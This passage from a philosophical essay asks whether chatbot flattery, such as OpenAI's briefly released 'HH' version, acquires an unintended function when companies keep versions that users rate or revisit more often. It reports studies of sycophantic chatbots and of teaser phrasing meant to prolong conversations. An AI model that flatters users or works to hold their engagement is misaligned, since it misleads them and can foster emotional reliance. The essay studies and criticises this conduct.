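| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice of three | Actively supported the user's views | Neutral or challenging | The agreeable version |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic than any commercial model they tested | Resembled ordinary ChatGPT | The ordinary version, slightly |

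All three results would make sense if people like roughly as much agreement as chatbots already give them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may have found the level users prefer. Selection could then be keeping sycophancy steady instead of raising it, much as it keeps the female-mimicking ruffs rare. So a flat trend could still mean that companies keep agreeable models because people like them.

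A flat trend would also appear if agreeableness made no difference to which models companies kept. Their models might all be about equally agreeable because they learn from similar text and ratings. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what happened to the candidates that companies rejected. If less agreeable candidates regularly lost A/B tests to more agreeable but otherwise similar ones, that would suggest that users' preferences had been maintaining the trait. The public record of HH shows only that a company can also remove a version for being too agreeable.

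What people talk about may also matter. Cheng and colleagues asked about personal matters, as did Ibrahim and colleagues, whereas many of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment involved money or calculation. Someone who has just quarrelled with a sister may want encouragement that would be of little use in working out a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people were keener to consult the chatbot on questions with correct answers than on moral ones, and they accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on matters closer to a person's identity.

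The appeal of agreement may also grow with time. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which most of them discussed personal topics with an AI model every other day. People who used a sycophantic version felt better understood from the start than those who used a neutral one, and the gap widened, although neither version remembered earlier conversations. By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. Researchers can't detect such changes in a conversation of a few minutes. The findings also cast some doubt on OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction, since people could remain satisfied with a chatbot for weeks because it agreed with them.

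Averages may hide sharp differences in how much users like flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Many users found ChatGPT's flattery irritating. They detected it by proposing bad business ideas or comparing its answers with those of rival chatbots, and some wrote instructions to make it more critical. Others, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, sought its affirmation. People who post about sycophancy on Reddit are not a representative sample of users, so the study can't show how common either group is. But if both groups are large, a version that pleases one will drive away some of the other, and the average demand for flattery may be close to zero. A company can avoid this problem by offering a choice of personalities,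 which also lets individual users, and not just the staff who choose the default, keep a flattering version in use.

### What companies say they optimise

A chatbot can keep people talking by agreeing with them, or by ending its replies with an offer or a teaser. Noshin and colleagues studied Reddit users, some of whom suspected that closing lines such as "Would you like me to..." were there to maximise engagement. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", including "You'll never believe...". The update confirms that the model used such phrasing, but not how it came to do so or whether the phrasing made conversations longer.

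OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful. Since October 2025, the company's guidelines for its models have discouraged language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. An August 2026 revision clarified how models should respond when a user starts from a false or unsupported premise. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is.

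Return visits are an ambiguous sign of usefulness, because people may come back for good answers or for praise. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use therefore isn't proof that a chatbot is doing someone good. The study doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed the heaviest users, since people who are already lonely may use it more.

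Return visits have nevertheless become important inside OpenAI. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalls that this was controversial because researchers had cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025, when HH won its tests, the share of people who returned daily or weekly was an important measure. In October 2025, the same month the guidelines began to discourage emotional reliance, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

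The memo shows that managers wanted more people to use ChatGPT, not that they wanted it to flatter users. A company can attract users with faster answers or a lower price, and OpenAI had publicly committed to testing for sycophancy. But if staff judge new versions by how many people return, and flattery brings some of them back, a flattering version gains an advantage regardless of the guidelines. The size of that advantage depends on the results of the company's own tests. In its published explanation of HH, OpenAI didn't mention that users had returned more often, which the public learned from its employees.

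## The argument that AI traits can have functions nobody intended

A company may release a flattering chatbot because test users came back to it more often, even though its own guidelines discourage flattery. The flattery might then be for something that nobody at the company meant it to be for. The argument for this conclusion has four premises:

1. Versions of an AI system differ in a trait, and later versions inherit it from earlier ones.
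2. People kept or copied versions with the trait partly because the trait had a certain effect, E.
3. Nobody with control over the trait intended it to have E.
4. If people keep or copy a trait partly because it has an effect, that effect is one of the trait's functions.

So E is a function of the trait, and nobody intended it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Only the last premise is philosophical. The first three are claims about the history of a particular trait, and they could be true of flattery but false of another trait.

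In legal theory, *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) defends a weaker claim, that an artifact can get its proper function from how people use it, without any author's intention. A text produced by an AI model could therefore be a law if people used it as one. This claim is weaker because those people would know what they were using the text for, whereas the argument above allows functions that neither authors nor users intend.

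### Whether there are enough versions

A critic could say that a chatbot's versions are a series of business decisions and not a lineage. A chatbot may have had only a handful of versions, compared with the millions of generations in the history of kidneys. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. HH, the flattering version that the company released in April 2025, was the default for only a few days.

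But selection can work quickly. In the simulated arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, each run that charged for tokens replaced only about 50 agents in a population of 20. By the end, the largest family of prompts accounted for 93% of the agents on average. Chance also has more influence over a short history. In the neutral runs, which replaced the same number of agents at random, the largest family still reached 32%.

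With few versions, we can't rely on long-run statistics to rule out chance, but we may be able to find out why somebody chose a version. If somebody released a version because of its test results, that one decision can explain why millions of people received the trait. Counting releases also understates the amount of selection, because OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately before combining them in an update. And a function doesn't require many competing versions. Artiga says that an umbrella would be for keeping off rain even if no other type of umbrella had ever existed.

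However, a function that nobody intended requires something to have been kept or copied. Artiga denies that the first item of a new kind can have such a function. So when HH's flattery first appeared in a candidate model, pleasing users was not yet its function. It could have become its function when OpenAI released that candidate to everyone because of how test users had reacted. The theory sets no minimum duration, so a function can last only a few days, although that sounds odd.

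### Whether the trait only came along with another

Many traits do not meet the second premise. One is the loss of accuracy in the token market, which was not the reason any prompt stayed in the population.

Flattery is harder to judge. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy slightly put users off, but the premise requires only that a less flattering candidate would have done worse. To test that, a company would have to reduce flattery below its usual level and change nothing else.

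Conlon and Schwardmann looked for evidence that flattery also has a more benign effect, making criticism easier to accept, and found none. Defenders of the argument therefore have to rely on the simpler suggestion that people like being agreed with.

The second premise includes the word "partly", so flattery need not have been the only reason HH won its tests. But if HH would have won by a wide margin without flattery, the flattery doesn't explain why OpenAI released that version.

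### Foresight, acceptance and intention

A critic may grant that flattery helped a version win and reply that the company therefore intended it. The staff saw the figures and released the model anyway. But this reply confuses three attitudes:

- Foresight: someone expects the trait to have the effect.
- Acceptance: someone expects the effect and goes ahead regardless.
- Intention: someone goes ahead in order to get the effect, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

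Artiga's gardener, who leaves wild plants uncut to annoy an allergic neighbour, has all three attitudes. Another gardener might know about the allergy but keep the plants for the bees. That gardener foresees and accepts the neighbour's sneezing without intending it, so annoying the neighbour is not a function of the plants.

The philosopher Michael Bratman drew the same distinction with two bomber pilots, in a passage that Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes. Terror Bomber attacks a school to kill the children and terrify the enemy population. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. Strategic Bomber has worried about these deaths and decided that destroying the plant outweighs them. Both pilots expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber treats their deaths as a means to victory.

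Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested a quick test for organisations, which is to ask whether the system would happily switch if it could do the good without the bad. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, the blogger Scott Alexander objects that an organisation may have no single answer, since a charity's board might be willing to switch when its chief executive is not. The test also identifies only people who want the bad effect for its own sake, and misses those who use it as a means. Even Terror Bomber might be glad to win without killing anyone. It is better to ask whether the actual plan relies on the effect. If the school turned out to be empty, Terror Bomber's plan would fail, but Strategic Bomber's would not.

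By this standard, a company that releases a chatbot because usage rose, without knowing why, intends the usage but not the flattery that caused it. OpenAI seems to have been close to this position with HH. It went ahead despite at least a vague warning, since staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and some testers thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI certainly wanted ChatGPT as a whole to please people, but the third premise is about the flattery, and there is no public evidence that anyone chose HH because it flattered people.

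The premise would be false of a company that measured both sycophancy and usage, concluded that flattery was bringing users back, and kept the flattering version for that reason. It would be false regardless of what the company's published guidelines said.

Facebook's boost for long chains of reshares is a harder case. Managers kept the boost to avoid losing interactions. If they kept it because they believed divisive posts were producing those interactions, they were using the posts as a means, even if they disliked them. If they knew only that removing the boost would reduce interactions, they accepted the posts without intending them. The leaked documents don't show which is true.

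People can also deny that they intended an outcome by describing their aims very narrowly. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) considers someone who can stop a deadly attacker only with a flame-thrower. The paper finds it plausible that this person intends to incapacitate the attacker, not to kill. But Terror Bomber could then say that the civilians only needed to *appear* dead, and the paper warns that it is hard to treat the two cases differently. Similarly, a manager who knew that flattery made conversations longer could claim to have wanted only the longer conversations.

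One way to reject this excuse is to deny that people are the final authority on what they intend. *What have I done?* argues that what we intend depends on the ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action, rather than on what we foresee or how closely an effect follows from the act. On that view, someone who knowingly sells a flattering model because flattery attracts customers may intend the flattery, whatever they tell themselves. This helps the critic when staff knew what they were releasing, but much less when they had only a usage figure and a feeling that something was off.

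Artiga's broad notion of control also includes users' intentions. A subscriber who picks a chatbot's personality for its praise intends the praise to please, so the third premise is false in that case. But a test user who gives a thumbs-up without noticing the flattery has no such intention.

### Whether a history can set a standard

Even if the first three premises are true, a critic can say that they explain only why a trait exists, not what it is supposed to do. For example, nobody reports a fault when a chatbot's compliment fails to please the user.

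Artiga argues that anyone who thinks natural selection sets a standard for organs probably has to accept that a similar process can set one for artifacts. The strength of this point depends on how similar the process has to be. Under the argument in this section, Boorse's gas leak has no function, because no later leak inherits anything from it. Schaffner's machine for duplicating ball bearings is a closer parallel because it makes copies. The bearings' smoothness has no function only because the fourth premise requires *people* to do the keeping or copying. Artiga makes a similar restriction for a different reason, to prevent most living things from having artifact functions, so the requirement may not be just a convenient way to exclude the bearings.

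The remaining standard is minimal. Earlier flattery pleased people, and a compliment so gushing that the user closes the window fails to do that. This failure is enough for Millikan's definition of a norm, which requires only a measure that things can depart from. But no company has promised to supply good flattery, so the fourth premise is false if a function requires someone to be answerable for it, as De Ridder's account of malfunction suggests. The premise is true if a function needs only to explain why a trait is there and provide a standard to measure it against. I see no reason to require more when the question is why a trait persists.

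The account of deployment functions in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* offers a way to avoid the fourth premise. If a company deploys a chatbot to bring users back, and flattery contributes to that, bringing them back is a deployment function of the flattery even if no developer has noticed it. If the company deploys the chatbot only to help people, the flattery has no such function. Whether the flattery has this function therefore depends on the company's present purpose instead of the trait's history. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) similarly asks where an AI system's purpose comes from. It considers the designers' intentions and whatever promotes the system's own survival, and says that the answer is far from obvious.

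### Verdicts on four traits

The main theories give different verdicts on whether each of these effects is a function:

| Trait and effect | Intention theory | Selection theory | System theory | Dual-aspect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery wins users' approval | No, unless someone chose it for that | Probably, in HH; unproven for later models | Yes, in explaining high ratings | Marginal in HH, if selected |
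| A closing question draws another message | Yes, if someone added or kept it for that | Unproven | Yes, if it works | Paradigm if intended and kept for this; marginal if only one |
| Divisive ranking draws comments | Only if managers used divisive posts as a means | Plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown | Yes, in explaining the number of comments | Marginal if only selected; paradigm if also intended |
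| Accuracy lost to cost-cutting saves money | No | No; short answers saved tokens and errors did not | No | No |

The theories agree that lost accuracy is not a function. A real firm might foresee that cheaper answers would be less accurate and sell them anyway, but the errors would be a side effect of saving money, not a means of saving it.

A developer might add the closing question "Would you like me to..." as a courtesy, and the company might keep it because conversations got longer. The question would then have one intended function and a different selected one. The company's test results and internal messages could show whether this happened, but they are not public, and that gap matters more in this case than the choice of theory.

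The theories differ most on whether flattery and divisive ranking have functions. These traits easily qualify under system theory, because a trait's function depends only on what it contributes now. This helps explain a high rating, but it gives no reason to expect the trait in the next version. Selection theory does give a reason, provided the company keeps choosing versions in the same way.

### Beer's saying and the 2025 debate

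Some people would reach the conclusion without any of these premises. The British management consultant Stafford Beer liked to say that "the purpose of a system is what it does", often shortened to POSIWID. He repeated it in a 2001 address in Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002). Beer thought that what a system does was a better starting point than anyone's good intentions, and Quality Digest quotes his view that a good observer will "impute" a system's purpose from its actions. *Systems* (2024), a post on Anil Dash's blog, goes further. It recommends assuming at the start that "the machine is never broken" and that its results are exactly what it was designed to produce.

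In 2025 Alexander called the saying obviously false. He argued that, by the same reasoning, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide. In a follow-up post, he added an argument from prediction. A hospital offered a cheap way to cure more patients would eventually adopt it. If its cure rate were about to rise to 70%, nobody there would accept a plan to bring it back down to 66%. We can therefore predict what the hospital will do by assuming that it wants to cure people, but not by assuming that it wants to cure two-thirds of them.

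Alexander also complained that people use the saying to pick whichever effect they like least and call it the purpose. His readers had defended it by giving it nine different meanings. One reader, Rob, wrote that anyone who continues a system with known outcomes tacitly accepts those outcomes as its real purpose. Rob treats acceptance as intention, which would make the children's deaths Strategic Bomber's purpose.

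Aashish Reddy gave a better defence in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*. Reddy holds that individuals have goals and systems have purposes, and that the two can differ. For Reddy, the saying misleads when a task is hard, as curing cancer is, but it is useful when an organisation's own incentives produce the outcome and different incentives would change it. Flattery fits this description better than the hospital's failures do, since a company can change what it rewards. But Reddy's condition is too broad, because New York could change its incentives and buy cleaner buses, and emitting carbon dioxide still wouldn't be the purpose of the old ones.

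The blog post *The Purpose of a System is what it Rewards* (robotelvis, 2025) proposed identifying an organisation's purpose by what it rewards people for. This excludes the carbon dioxide, because nobody earns a bonus for producing it. The blogger, who had worked at Meta, said Meta judged employees on getting people to spend more time looking at screens and clicking on advertisements, whereas Google Search rewarded making search useful. One reader objected that rewards can be poor proxies for purpose. For example, a political party may reward fundraising because it needs money to win power and change the country.

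In the discussion of *The Purpose of a System is what it Rewards*, another reader, Douglas Knight, came very close to a selection theory by suggesting that a system's purpose is whatever it does that contributes to its continuing existence. On this view, a bus system's purpose is to carry passengers rather than to emit carbon dioxide, because only carrying passengers helps to produce next year's buses. Another commenter, robotelvis, called the idea fascinating but warned that it is easy to invent a story in which some bad effect keeps an organisation going. Elster made much the same complaint about sociologists. Because such stories are easy to invent, a chatbot's behaviour alone can't establish the second premise, which needs evidence from tests and decisions.

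*POSIWID*, a newsletter essay, takes the idea of selection too far when it says that the purpose of wheat is to produce more wheat and that the grain people eat is a by-product. Farmers replant wheat largely because people eat the grain, so feeding people is one of the effects that explain why wheat is still grown. Similarly, it would be misleading to say that a chatbot's flattery is for getting the model released without adding that it does so by pleasing users.

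### Malfunction, repair and responsibility

If pleasing users was a selected function of HH's flattery, then the flattery was working when it won the A/B tests. The chatbot as a whole was still malfunctioning, because OpenAI had built it to give honest help. Both can be true because the trait and the product have different functions. Dash's rule that the machine is never broken would allow only the first description, so it could not account for the users' complaint that their assistant had become worse.

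In its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, "can have unintended side effects". If the argument is right, "side effect" is misleading. Flattery may have started as a side effect of training for other qualities, but it stopped being one if it helped HH get released.

This affects what counts as a repair. Repairing a fan that has stopped cooling restores its function. Removing flattery that works would take away one of the trait's functions, much as breeding Bassets with short ears would. It would restore only the chatbot's function. The flattery would also be likely to return if the company kept choosing versions by the same tests, because the next flattering candidate would have the same advantage.

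OpenAI's response included both sorts of change. It dealt with the model people were using by rewriting the system prompt and then restoring the earlier version. It also promised to change how it chose models, for example by testing for sycophancy and letting volunteers try some versions before release. Only these promised changes could stop another flattering version from being chosen in the same way. They would be sensible even if the fourth premise were false, because the case for them depends on what caused the release, not on whether we call that effect a function.

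*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues more generally that some unwanted behaviour is a structural feature of AI systems, to be managed rather than eliminated. If designers specify an end without considering what it requires, a system may learn effective means that they would reject. The paper distinguishes this predictable behaviour from accidents, in which training data, users and circumstances combine in ways nobody anticipated. Flattery that wins ratings resembles the predictable kind, so there is reason to expect it to recur while ratings matter. It need not be accepted as permanent, though, because developers also decide how much ratings matter.

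Developers, not the model, are responsible when a trait has an unintended function, because they chose the tests, read the results and released the version that won. The users who clicked thumbs-up aren't responsible either, because each judged only a few replies and none could see the combined effect of the ratings. OpenAI accepted this when it wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

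The kind of blame may depend on whether the harm was intended. The traditional principle of double effect sometimes permits people to cause a harm they foresee but don't intend, if the good they are pursuing is important enough. Sargeant's version also requires due diligence to minimise the harm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* notes that what counts as due diligence depends on a person's circumstances and the options available. A company that didn't intend to flatter anyone can still be at fault for choosing a careless test or ignoring a warning. OpenAI would have less excuse for releasing another version like HH now that it knows what to test for.
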